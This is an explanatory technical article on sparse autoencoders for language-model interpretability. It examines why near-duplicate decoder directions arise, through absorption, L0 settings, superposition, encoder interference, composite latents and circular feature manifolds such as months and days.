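The last column shows why training may still produce few pairs with a cosine very close to 1. A mixed latent with a cosine of 0.995 to the parent's latent reduces squared error by only 0.01 compared with using the parent's latent alone, and only on inputs that contain the child. A latent for a missing concept would usually reduce it more. This may partly explain why Michaud and colleagues found so few neighbors above 0.97 in Gemma Scope, although their check for dead latents points to other causes too.

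### Absorption

If the SAE keeps its parent latent alongside a mixed latent, the parent latent no longer needs to fire when the child is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The parent latent appears to represent the whole parent concept, but it doesn't fire on some examples because a more specific latent supplies the parent's direction there.

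The researchers first produced absorption in artificial data with four concepts, whose directions were perpendicular in 50 dimensions. Each concept had strength 1 when present. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million inputs. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

They then made a single change, so that the second concept occurred only together with the first, but still in 5% of inputs. The latent for the first concept kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing when the second concept was present. The latent for the second concept now had a decoder direction that combined both concepts. The latents for the other two concepts did not change.

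Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, so a penalty with a weight of only 0.00003 was enough to produce absorption. Absorption lowers L1 from 2 to 1.41 on inputs that contain both concepts, but it also means the first latent fails to activate on a fifth of the examples of its concept.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in language models using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but on "short", a latent for that specific word fired instead. To see whether the "short" latent also carried the first letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general latent's value. But the "short"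 latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the first-letter direction.

Removing the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing it had no significant effect after the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent's decoder vector. The latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general latent would normally provide.

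This is strong evidence for absorption, but these latents aren't near-duplicates. The first letter is a small part of what the "short" latent represents. If two word latents each have a cosine of 0.12 with the first-letter direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.014. Absorption produces near-duplicates only when the parent makes up most of both directions, as in the example with $r = 0.3$.

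Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested. In Gemma Scope, it was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Their measure counts a case only if none of the general latents fire and one other latent clearly dominates. It therefore excludes inputs where the general latent still fires weakly, and probably misses many cases.

### Partial absorption

A general latent can also hand over only part of its activation. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a lemma about this as motivation for a training penalty meant to prevent splitting and absorption. In a slightly restated form, let $s$ be the share of the parent's strength that moves from the parent latent to the child latent. If the parent has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, the total L1 is

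$$(1 - s)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(s z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

The first term is the parent latent's remaining activation. The second is the activation of the child latent, which now points along $s z_1 p + z_2 c$. The total falls steadily as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. With $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0.3$, the values are as follows.

| Share moved, $s$ | Total L1 | L0 | Cosine of child latent with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 2 | 0 |
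| 0.25 | 1.14 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 |

L1 falls from the first small step of the move, and 85% of the reduction comes in the first half, so training with an L1 penalty might stop partway, with both latents active and their directions fairly similar. L0 doesn't change until the parent latent is completely inactive. A TopK SAE gets no sparsity benefit until then, when a slot opens for another latent that can reduce the error.

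The paper's formula for the mixed direction is reversed relative to its table of activations, but the argument works once this is corrected. A more important limitation is that the lemma compares solutions that reconstruct equally well. A latent has only one decoder direction, so a mixed latent can reconstruct both the parent and the child exactly only if they always occur in the same proportion. If the child's strength rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the parent's stays at 1, the latent for $p + 0.3c$ leaves a squared error of about 0.04.

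The SAE could remove that error by adding a latent for $p + 0.5c$. The cosine between the two mixed directions would be 0.985. Both latents would represent the same parent and child in different proportions, so they wouldn't be exact copies or represent different sub-concepts. This simple case of tiling needs only two concepts whose strengths vary separately.

### What must be true of the best dictionary?

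*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whereas the examples so far compare one solution with another. The theory makes no assumptions about how the data arose, but it uses an L1 penalty and allows only positive activations. It applies to both ways of handling decoder vector length described in the first section, because their optimal solutions differ only in scaling.

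One of these conditions concerns the inputs on which a given latent $i$ is off. Each such input gives a list of how active every other latent is, as a multiple of that latent's average activation. Each other latent also has a target, 1 minus its cosine with latent $i$. In an optimal dictionary, some weighted average of these lists must match all the targets at once, which means that the targets lie in the convex hull of the lists. If no average matches, adding a small mixture of the other latents' activity to latent $i$'s, or subtracting such a mixture from it, would lower the loss.

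For a pair of latents that are sometimes both off, the condition reduces to

$$1 - \cos(d_i, d_j) \le \frac{\text{highest activation of } j \text{ while } i \text{ is off}}{\text{average activation of } j}$$

Let latent $i$ represent dogs and latent $j$ represent Labradors. Every Labrador is a dog, so if both latents fire whenever their concept is present, the Labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off. The right side is then zero, so the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a parent latent and a child latent that fires only alongside it. Moving a little of the parent's activation to the child would lower the loss, as in the table above.

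Absorption and splitting both remove the problem, because the latents are then active on different inputs. With absorption, the dog latent is off on Labradors, so the right side is large. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent for each breed.

When two latents fire on different inputs, similar directions make the condition easier to meet. With a cosine of 0.95, latent $j$ only has to reach 5% of its average activation at some point while $i$ is off. Such latents also meet the condition if their directions are identical, because the left side is then zero. The condition explains why nested pairs should disappear, but it can't distinguish duplicates from sub-concepts.

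Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it. However, the condition is easy to satisfy, because a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. The test can still detect nested pairs, since 146 pairs failed when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from four layers earlier.

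Some pairs also became nested on text that differed from the training data. For example, a latent for foreign words in English text fired almost everywhere on French or German Wikipedia, so latents for common grammatical patterns fired only where it did. Researchers who compare when two latents fire should use text similar to the SAE's training data.

A related condition makes latents in a small dictionary include parts of concepts that have no latent of their own. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for Labradors, the dog latent's direction has to include some of the Labrador direction, even if the two concepts are perpendicular. A small SAE's mathematics latent would likewise tilt toward algebra and geometry. Suppose that half of the mathematical text is algebra and half is geometry, and that each adds its own component of length 0.3 to a shared mathematics component of length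 1. If the latent points along the average of the two, its cosine with a larger SAE's algebra latent is 0.98, compared with 0.958 for a pure mathematics direction. Comparisons between SAEs of different widths may therefore make the underlying concepts look more closely related than they are.

### When do extra latents stop helping?

Dorrell finds that two latents are always enough for data that varies along a single line. Their directions are opposite, with a cosine of −1, so they are not near-duplicates.

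The decoder's offset explains why. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the offset is 3, one latent can add the amounts above it and another can subtract the amounts below it, and the total L1 is $2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6$. With an offset of 1, one latent is enough, but the total is 10. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median. If more than half of the inputs have the lowest value, the median equals that value and one latent is enough.

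A third latent for an isolated group of large values would not lower the loss, because it would have to point the same way as one of the first two and would need the same activation to reach those values. Adding similar latents therefore doesn't improve the objective when a concept varies only in strength. In a simulation with ten available latents, Dorrell found that only two were active after training, although solutions with several copies would have had the same loss. Training can evidently avoid copies even when the loss doesn't penalize them, at least in a very small problem.

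In more dimensions, the objective keeps improving over many more added latents. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent that points straight from the offset to that input can reconstruct it with less total activation. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore uses at most one latent per input, and two inputs can share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the offset. In a test with data shaped like a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

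In the notation of the first section, inputs within $\lambda/2$ of the offset need no latent, because the penalty would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Extra latents also stop helping at this distance. If a dictionary is already a local optimum and no input has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$, no wider dictionary can have a lower loss.

Activations in a language model vary in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so few are likely to lie on exactly the same ray. An L1 SAE of unlimited width would therefore approach the extreme case Gao and colleagues described, with one latent for each input. Many of its directions would be almost parallel because many activations are. These latents wouldn't be exact copies, but most wouldn't represent separate concepts.

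This limit is far from any SAE in use, since even 34 million latents are few compared with the billions of tokens available for training. But it shows that the L1 objective has no built-in point at which the dictionary matches the model's concepts and extra latents stop helping. Training a TopK SAE creates less pressure towards this limit, because once $k$ latents can reconstruct every input exactly, using fewer doesn't reduce the loss.

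### What does the encoder change?

Dorrell's conditions describe ideal dictionary learning, where the activations can take whatever values minimize the loss, but an SAE has to compute its activations with an encoder. Meeting the conditions is also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

The encoder matters most when decoder directions are similar. In the ideal solution, each latent's activation depends on how active the others are, and latents with similar directions suppress one another. An ordinary encoder computes each latent separately, without this suppression. It is guaranteed to match the ideal solution when the decoder directions are perpendicular, but near-duplicate directions are almost parallel.

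In the example with $r = 0.3$, the parent latent should have an activation of 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is also present. With a bias of zero, its encoder has to subtract at least $3.33c$ from $p$, because $1 - 3.33 \times 0.3$ is about zero. The resulting vector, $p - 3.33c$, is 73 degrees from the latent's decoder direction and magnifies any interference along $c$ by more than three times. With $r = 0.1$, the factor would be ten. A different bias can reduce the angle but makes the latent more sensitive to changes in the parent's strength.

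An encoder may therefore fail to separate two very similar directions even when the ideal solution would use both. This may help explain why Choi and colleagues found many more duplicated latents when they replaced the encoder with a separate optimization for each input. Their version is closer to the ideal problem, in which copies carry no penalty, and its optimization did not avoid copies, unlike the one in Dorrell's small simulation.

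### Setting L0 too low or too high

The wrong L0 can also bring decoder directions together, even if neither concept is a parent of the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated concepts to improve its reconstructions, and that too high an L0 also leads to mixing.

A small example shows how a low L0 does this. In it, two concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1. A third of the inputs contain only the first concept, a third only the second, and a third both. A TopK SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If each latent points along one concept, the SAE reconstructs the first two kinds of input exactly but leaves a squared error of 1 on inputs with both. Tilting one latent toward the other concept lowers the total error over the three kinds of input from 1 to 0.38 at the best tilt, about 32 degrees.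 The cosine between the two latents is then 0.53, although the concepts are perpendicular.

Absorption differs because it saves activation without worsening the reconstruction. Here the SAE can't reconstruct every input, and mixing reduces the resulting error. If a BatchTopK SAE could use an average of four latents for every three inputs, the pure directions would reconstruct every input and this reason for mixing would disappear.

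If L0 is too high, the training objective doesn't fully determine the latents' directions. Suppose an input contains a single concept with direction $u$, and a TopK SAE has $k = 2$. Two latents, each 10 degrees from $u$ on opposite sides, can reconstruct the input exactly by firing equally, because their components perpendicular to $u$ cancel. The cosine between them is 0.94, yet neither points along $u$. TopK doesn't penalize the size of activations, so this pair does as well as one accurate latent. An L1 penalty would favor the accurate latent, but the pair's total activation is only 1.5% higher.

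The right L0 is hard to determine for a real language model. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents missed many words but made few false detections in SAEs with a low L0, and missed few words but made many false detections in SAEs with a high L0. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second. It also varied by letter, and they caution against treating any of these values as optimal. An L0 that suits one concept may therefore be too low or too high for another in the same SAE.

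## Does superposition explain near-duplicates?

The training objective of an SAE can produce almost parallel decoder directions by itself. Another common explanation is superposition in the language model, whose overlapping directions might show up as near-duplicates in the SAE. People use "superposition" to mean at least three different claims in this explanation.

- According to the packing explanation, the language model has many fine-grained concepts with almost parallel directions, and a wide SAE finds them one by one. Bricken and colleagues hold a version of this view. They describe superposition as a noisy simulation, in which a small network approximates a much larger and sparser one.
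- According to the interference explanation, the model has one direction for a concept, but overlapping concepts make it hard to detect. Different contexts need different encoder vectors, so the SAE learns several latents with nearly the same decoder direction. This is an inference from how encoders work, and the evidence for it is indirect.
- According to the composite explanation, the model has a smaller set of basic concepts, and many latents of a wide SAE represent combinations of them. Two combinations that share most of their parts have similar directions. Leask and colleagues' example of colors and shapes belongs here.

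Only the packing explanation puts the near-duplicate directions in the language model itself.

### Does a layer run out of room?

The simplest version of the packing explanation is that a layer has no space left. The Welch bound, a classical result about sets of vectors, gives the least overlap that a shortage of space can force. Take $N$ directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $d$, and write all their dot products into a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The squares of the entries add up to at least $N^2/d$, because the table has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues and these sum to $N$. The $N$ entries on the diagonal are all 1. Subtracting them and dividing by the number of remaining entries, $N(N-1)$, gives a minimum for the average squared cosine. The largest cosine, ignoring its sign, is at least the square root of this minimum:

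$$\max_{i \neq j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - d}{d\,(N - 1)}}$$

The bound is about 0.02 for 262,144 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Adding more directions hardly changes it, because it can never exceed $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is also about 0.02.

The best possible arrangement may not reach this bound, but it does at least as well as a random dictionary of this size, whose closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.15. A shortage of space can therefore force a largest cosine of between 0.02 and 0.15, far below 0.9. A layer with 2,304 dimensions has room for more than $10^{800}$ directions with every pairwise cosine below 0.9, because each added direction rules out only the directions within 26 degrees of it, which make up less than one part in $10^{800}$ of the space.

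Concept directions can become crowded if something confines them to a few dimensions. In a plane, 14 evenly spaced directions are enough to give neighbors a cosine similarity of 0.90. But the crowding then comes from whatever confines them, such as a shared meaning, rather than from the total number of concepts.

The directions in real dictionaries are also less evenly spread than random ones. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. A commenter on his post compared the decoder directions of the latents that fired reasonably often. The cosines between them had a variance of 0.002, four times the value for random directions. Nanda replied that numbers this small might not mean much, and an average over all pairs is little evidence about the closest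 ones. Still, if a need to save space determined the directions, they should be at least as close to perpendicular as random ones.

### Where do small networks put related concepts?

Even with room to spare, a network might place certain concepts close together. Elhage and colleagues tested this in small networks that compress a list of concept strengths into fewer dimensions and then read it back. If $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $b_j$ is a bias, an input that contains only concept $i$ at strength 1 produces a false reading for concept $j$ of

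$$\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$$

The loss includes the square of this reading. With a bias of zero, two concepts of length one at a cosine of 0.9 add 0.81 to the loss whenever one occurs without the other. Leaving a concept out would add 1 when it occurs at full strength, which is not much more. A negative bias could remove the false reading, but the network would have to make both vectors longer to compensate. At a cosine of 0.9, the squared length would have to be 10 and the bias −9, which would also magnify interference from everything else.

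A negative dot product causes no error on such an input, because the ReLU sets the reading to zero. Two rare concepts can therefore share one dimension if they point in opposite directions along it. This fits the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, which requires overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover each concept to a stated accuracy. As the two concepts become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance. If both pointed the same way along that dimension, no decoder could tell them apart.

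Elhage and colleagues then varied which concepts occurred together. They used two dimensions for most of these networks so they could plot every direction.

| Concepts | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Two pairs, with the members of a pair always occurring together | Members of a pair perpendicular |
| Three pairs of the same kind | Members of a pair side by side |
| Two pairs, with the members of a pair never occurring together | Members of a pair opposite |

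Concepts that occur together get perpendicular directions when the network has enough dimensions, and side-by-side directions when it doesn't. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring concepts, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, but they overlapped with directions in the other set.

Even in the side-by-side arrangement, the directions are much less similar than near-duplicates. When the three pairs were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon, in which neighbors have a cosine of 0.5. As the pairs became more common, the two directions within a pair merged into one. This had happened to one pair when each pair occurred in about 5% to 15% of inputs, and to all three at 25% to 50%. The merged direction represents the sum of the two concepts, and the network no longer stores the difference between them. An SAE would then find one direction,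 with no second concept for another latent to represent.

These results create a problem for the packing explanation. Algebra and geometry rarely occur on the same token, so a network of this kind should give them opposite directions. They can still be near-duplicates if both contain a large mathematics component, as in the sibling formula. That formula assumed that the siblings' own components were perpendicular. If the components are opposite instead, the cosine is

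$$\frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the cosine similarity is 0.83 for opposite components and 0.92 for perpendicular ones. The components of ten siblings can't all be opposite to one another, and spreading them as evenly as possible gives 0.91. In this case the similarity comes entirely from the shared component, and packing reduces it slightly.

A language model may have such a component because it lets later layers respond to mathematics in general by reading a single direction, without separate weights for algebra, geometry and every other branch. The toy networks had no later layers, and their loss scored each concept separately, so such a component would not have helped them.

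### When overlap helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found more clustering when it replaced independent artificial concepts with words from internet text. Each input lists which words occur in a passage, and a small network has to store that list in fewer dimensions than there are words. When words often occur together, the network can arrange their directions so that the interference between them strengthens correct readings. ReLUs still filter out false readings. The directions for words with related meanings form clusters, and some directions form cycles. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

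A small calculation suggests why weight decay matters. Suppose two concepts always occur together at strength 1, and their directions have the same squared length $a$ and a cosine of $c$. The reading for each is $a(1 + c)$, which has to equal 1. Perpendicular directions therefore need a squared length of 1, but directions with a cosine of 0.5 need only 0.67, so overlap lets the network use smaller weights. However, when one concept occurs alone with $c = 0.5$, its own reading falls to 0.67 and the absent concept gets a false reading of 0.33. Overlap is therefore more useful the closer the two concepts are to always occurring together.

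This gives the packing explanation a cause other than a lack of room. It would apply most directly to near-duplicates that fire together, but the similar latents that Lim and colleagues studied rarely did. The two findings may still be compatible, because the word lists record what occurs anywhere in a passage, while a latent fires on individual tokens. Two words from the same passage could have similar directions even if their latents never fire on the same token.

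### One direction, several encoders

The interference explanation is based on the fact that an encoder vector may have to point away from overlapping concepts. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, excluding latents that almost never fired.

A two-dimensional example shows how one concept might need two encoders. Let quoted speech have the direction $(1, 0)$. In novels, it overlaps with a concept whose direction is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and in court records with one whose direction is $(0.6,\ -0.8)$. The table shows the dot product of each concept's direction with each of three encoder vectors.

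| Encoder vector | Quoted speech | Overlapping concept in novels | Overlapping concept in court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $(1,\ -0.75)$ | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| $(1,\ 0.75)$ | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

No single encoder vector can give 1 for quoted speech and 0 for both of the others. Two latents together can, if each handles one kind of text. They would have the same decoder direction, but the cosine similarity between their encoder vectors would be only 0.28.

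Each latent would have to stay off in the other's texts, where it would otherwise give a false reading of 1.2. This is possible if the activation also encodes the kind of text. The encoder for the novels latent can then subtract a large multiple of the court-records direction, which keeps the latent off in court records regardless of which other concepts are present.

The same argument works in more dimensions. An encoder vector in $d$ dimensions has $d$ degrees of freedom. It uses one to output 1 for its own concept, so it can exactly cancel at most $d - 1$ independent directions, or 2,303 in Gemma 2 2B. If a concept occurs with 2,000 others in one set of contexts and a different 2,000 in another, one encoder vector can't cancel all 4,000, but two could cancel 2,000 each and stay inactive in the other's contexts. Copies that are active in different contexts need not increase the loss, and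 training could favor them because they detect the concept better.

However, an SAE doesn't need exact cancellation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the expected interference depends on both the dot products of the overlapping concepts and how often those concepts are present. One encoder can cancel interference from the common concepts, while the threshold suppresses interference from the rare ones.

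The remaining interference could still matter. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1, with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A latent with identical encoder and decoder vectors and a threshold of 0.5 would then fire falsely on about 0.8% of inputs. For a concept that occurs on 0.1% of inputs, false detections would outnumber real ones by eight to one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would nearly eliminate false detections, but the latent would miss about 17% of real occurrences. An encoder that cancels some of the interference improves this tradeoff.

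Shi and colleagues provide theoretical support for a limit on single encoders. They report that one linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active concepts to recover every combination of them, while sparse optimization, which fits each input separately, needs a width that grows only about linearly. For 100 active concepts, the quadratic rule suggests a width of around 10,000, well above 2,304, although the figure depends on constants and on the error allowed. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so the limit applies to it only loosely.

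This explanation also requires that a second latent for one concept reduce the SAE's error more than a latent for a missing concept would. If interference adds an error of 0.21 to a concept's strength, removing it lowers the squared error by about 0.04 each time the concept occurs. A latent for a missing concept of strength 1 lowers the squared error by up to 1. The concept with a second encoder would therefore have to be more than 20 times as common as the missing one. Near-duplicates should then be concentrated among frequent, strongly active latents. Zhang and Wang did find more of them there, but other explanations predict the same.

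### Evidence for the interference explanation

If latents with closer neighbors need more specialized encoders, their encoder vectors should be less similar to their decoder vectors. O'Neill and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE with 9,216 latents for abstracts of computer science papers. The cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors averaged 0.57 and tended to be lower for latents whose nearest neighbor was closer. They describe the correlation as slight and offer interference only as a possible reason.

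We would also expect this correlation if the neighbors represented different concepts. An algebra latent and a geometry latent with similar decoder directions need encoders that distinguish them, and so do a parent latent and a composite latent. The result supports the idea that overlap changes encoders, but it doesn't show that several encoders detect the same concept.

The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang examined fit the interference explanation somewhat better, since they had similar effects on the model but seldom fired together. This case also has another interpretation, because the two latents fire on different grammatical categories.

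*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives more direct evidence that extra content can disrupt detection. It studies latents that stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific, although the original content is still there. To test whether interference could be responsible, the researchers added random amounts of randomly chosen decoder directions to a language model's activations. Some active latents stopped firing, but too rarely to explain the losses on real prompts. A second latent could be useful for detecting content that the first one misses in this way, but the experiment didn't test whether near-duplicates do this.

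*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) is the closest published work on the encoder itself. It measures interference using both the concepts' directions and how often the concepts are active together, and studies how a single encoder handles many different sets of active concepts. Applying this work to several latents that share one direction would be a further step.

A tied SAE, which forces each encoder vector to be parallel to its decoder vector, could test that step. Two latents with the same decoder direction would then also have the same encoder direction, so they couldn't specialize in different contexts. *Broken Latents* points out that a tied SAE can reduce interference between latents only by making their directions as close to perpendicular as possible. If tied SAEs had far fewer near-duplicates at the same width and L0, that would fit the interference explanation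 but not establish it. The same study found tied SAEs more resistant to mixing concepts, so the composite explanation also predicts a drop.

### Fine-grained concepts or composites?

The packing and composite explanations can describe the same vectors. A latent for algebra along $p + r u$ might represent a single fine-grained concept that happens to resemble geometry, or it might combine mathematics, $p$, with a separate concept, $u$. Interpretability researchers have therefore mainly debated two hypotheses. In one, the most finely split latents are the model's real concepts, and a small SAE merges them because it has too few latents. In the other, the real concepts are the parts, such as $p$ and $u$, and a large SAE combines them because activating one combined latent is sparser than activating one for each part.

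Bricken and colleagues favor the first hypothesis. They also expected the SAE's loss to discourage superposition within the dictionary, since otherwise there might be superposition "all the way down". But the calculations on mixed directions showed that a sparsity penalty can reward overlapping latents, so the loss doesn't reliably prevent superposition within the dictionary.

Supporters of the composite hypothesis argue that an SAE may learn a latent for a combination of common concepts instead of one for a rare concept. Suppose a model has three perpendicular concepts, two that are common and often occur together and one that is rare. An SAE with three latents could have one for each concept. Or it could have one for the first common concept alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, with none for the rare concept.

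An ordinary encoder can implement the second arrangement. If the first two concepts have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, the three latents can compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Exactly one of these is positive whenever either concept is present. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the two concepts occur together. Ignoring the third, rare concept raises the loss by about 0.90 each time it occurs. The combined latent therefore gives a lower average loss if the two concepts occur together more than about 16 times as often as the rare one occurs. Concept frequencies in text differ by far more than that, so this should be common.

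A fourth latent could represent the rare concept, but a wider SAE could also use its extra latents for combinations of common concepts. The first two concepts alone can use several more latents if they occur in varying proportions, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. In a real model, common combinations can therefore use latents that could have represented rare concepts, at every width.

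If the model represents the word "the" and the subject of the text separately, an SAE could learn a latent for each frequent combination. This could account for families such as the hundred or more latents for "the" in different contexts. These latents would all share the direction for "the", but they would be near-duplicates only if that direction was much stronger than the subject directions. If the two parts were equally strong, latents that shared only the "the" direction would have a cosine similarity of just 0.5.

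High similarity between split latents fits both hypotheses. A better test is whether a change of context shifts the decoder direction the same way for different words, much as "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman" in word vectors. For example, a dictionary might have separate latents for "the" in mathematics, "the" in law, "a" in mathematics and "a" in law. Subtracting the law direction from the mathematics direction for each word gives two difference vectors. If the latents are composites of word and context, these vectors should be nearly parallel, because both represent the change from law to mathematics. If each latent represents its own fine-grained concept, there is no reason to expect the differences to match, and unrelated differences in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

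The meta-SAE results are a partial test of this kind. Shared parts explained more of the decoder directions than would be expected if the directions represented independent fine-grained concepts, but the unexplained remainder could contain either kind of structure.

### Similarity that the SAE adds

Artificial data makes it possible to hold superposition fixed and see how much similarity comes from the SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 50 concepts in 40 dimensions, so at least one pair of concepts had to have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.07 or more (the Welch bound). They trained SAEs at a range of L0 values, with five random seeds for each, and measured the average similarity between decoder directions. It was lowest when L0 was close to the true number of active concepts and rose when L0 was too low or too high. The data did not change, so the SAE's settings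 must have caused the increase.

SAEs can also mix concepts when the data have no superposition, as in the absorption experiment with perpendicular concepts. The composite explanation therefore doesn't require superposition in the language model, even though it implies that the SAE has more overlapping directions than the model. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), narrow SAEs also mix correlated concepts when they have too few latents.

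Nanda found a case that makes it unsafe to distinguish real directions from ones created by the SAE by checking whether they recur across training runs. About 60% of the latents in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions were scattered. A second SAE with a different random seed had a similar group, and the average encoder directions of the two groups had a cosine of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign of something real in the language model, but he could not find out what the direction meant.

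A commenter suggested that these latents were slowly dying. If the penalty pushes useless latents to fire as rarely as possible, they should all move toward the encoder direction that activations almost never point along. That direction would recur across seeds because it depends on the language model, but the repetition would still come from SAE training. Nanda found the idea persuasive. When he later trained an SAE on a two-layer model with the same settings, very few of these rarely firing latents appeared, but he had also switched to a different set of activations, so the reason for the change is unclear.

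### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could compare the three explanations by deleting one latent of a near-duplicate pair and refitting the activations of the others. The refitting would use sparse optimization instead of the encoder, because it finds the best activations for each input separately and so accounts for interference between the remaining latents. The researcher would also need to use sparse optimization before the deletion, because it lowers the reconstruction error even with every latent in place.

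| Explanation | What determines which latent fires | Result of deleting one latent and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | Which fine-grained concept is present | The error rises, and no few other latents can remove it |
| Interference | Which unrelated concepts are also present | The other latent takes over, with no increase in error or L0 |
| Composites | Which additional basic concept is present | Latents for the parts take over, with a higher L0 |

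The composite result requires latents for the basic parts, which a wide SAE may lack. The researcher could add them from a narrower SAE. The researcher would also have to test whether an error in the packing case changes the language model's predictions, since a difference in the activations may not affect later computation.

Existing results with optimization don't settle the question. Choi and colleagues found far more near-duplicates when they replaced the encoder with optimization, whereas the interference explanation predicts fewer. But they trained the dictionary this way from the start, with an L1 penalty, which doesn't discourage copies. Refitting a finished dictionary avoids this problem.

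A continuous concept could be mistaken for a composite in this experiment. If a latent covers the middle of an arc, the latents on either side can replace it by firing together, because their sum points toward the middle. L0 would rise, as it does for a composite, but the replacements would be other near-duplicates, whereas the parts of a composite can point in very different directions.

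## Can a concept with several dimensions fill a dictionary with similar directions?

Each latent adds only one fixed direction, so an SAE needs several latents for a concept that varies in more than strength. For example, the months of the year form a cycle, so a language model may represent December near both November and January. Training may keep adding latents to such a concept even when a few would be enough.

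### Months and days on a ring

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how the language model Mistral-7B represents months and days of the week. They put each name into the same set of sentences, subtracted each sentence's average activation, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. The months formed a ring, and so did the days. Moving an activation around either ring changed the probabilities the model gave to month or day names.

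Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for colors, temperatures and ages. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so position on these shapes affects what the model does.

Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A ring has one coordinate, the position along it, but lies in a plane, so it takes up two dimensions of the activation space. A curve that bends in more directions still has one coordinate but takes up more dimensions.

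### How many latents can a circle use?

Suppose a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an SAE covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents. Neighbors are $360°/n$ apart, so their cosine similarity is $\cos(360°/n)$. Two neighboring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly, and the average L1 norm of their activations is $\tan(\delta/2)/(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the angle between them in radians. If only one latent can be active per point, the largest error is $\sin(180°/n)$.

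| Latents | Cosine between neighbors | Average L1 with two latents active | Largest error with one latent active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly, but more latents lower the L1 penalty. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a similar circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until dozens were representing the circle.

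With 24 latents, neighboring latents count as near-duplicates at most thresholds, but they are neither copies nor sub-concepts. Rotating all the latents together by five degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so we can't learn anything about the language model from the boundaries between them.

Months are a less clear case. There are only twelve, so each of twelve latents could correspond to one month, and "March" would then be a correct label rather than a name for an arbitrary slice. Ages and temperatures fit the circle example better because they have no natural divisions.

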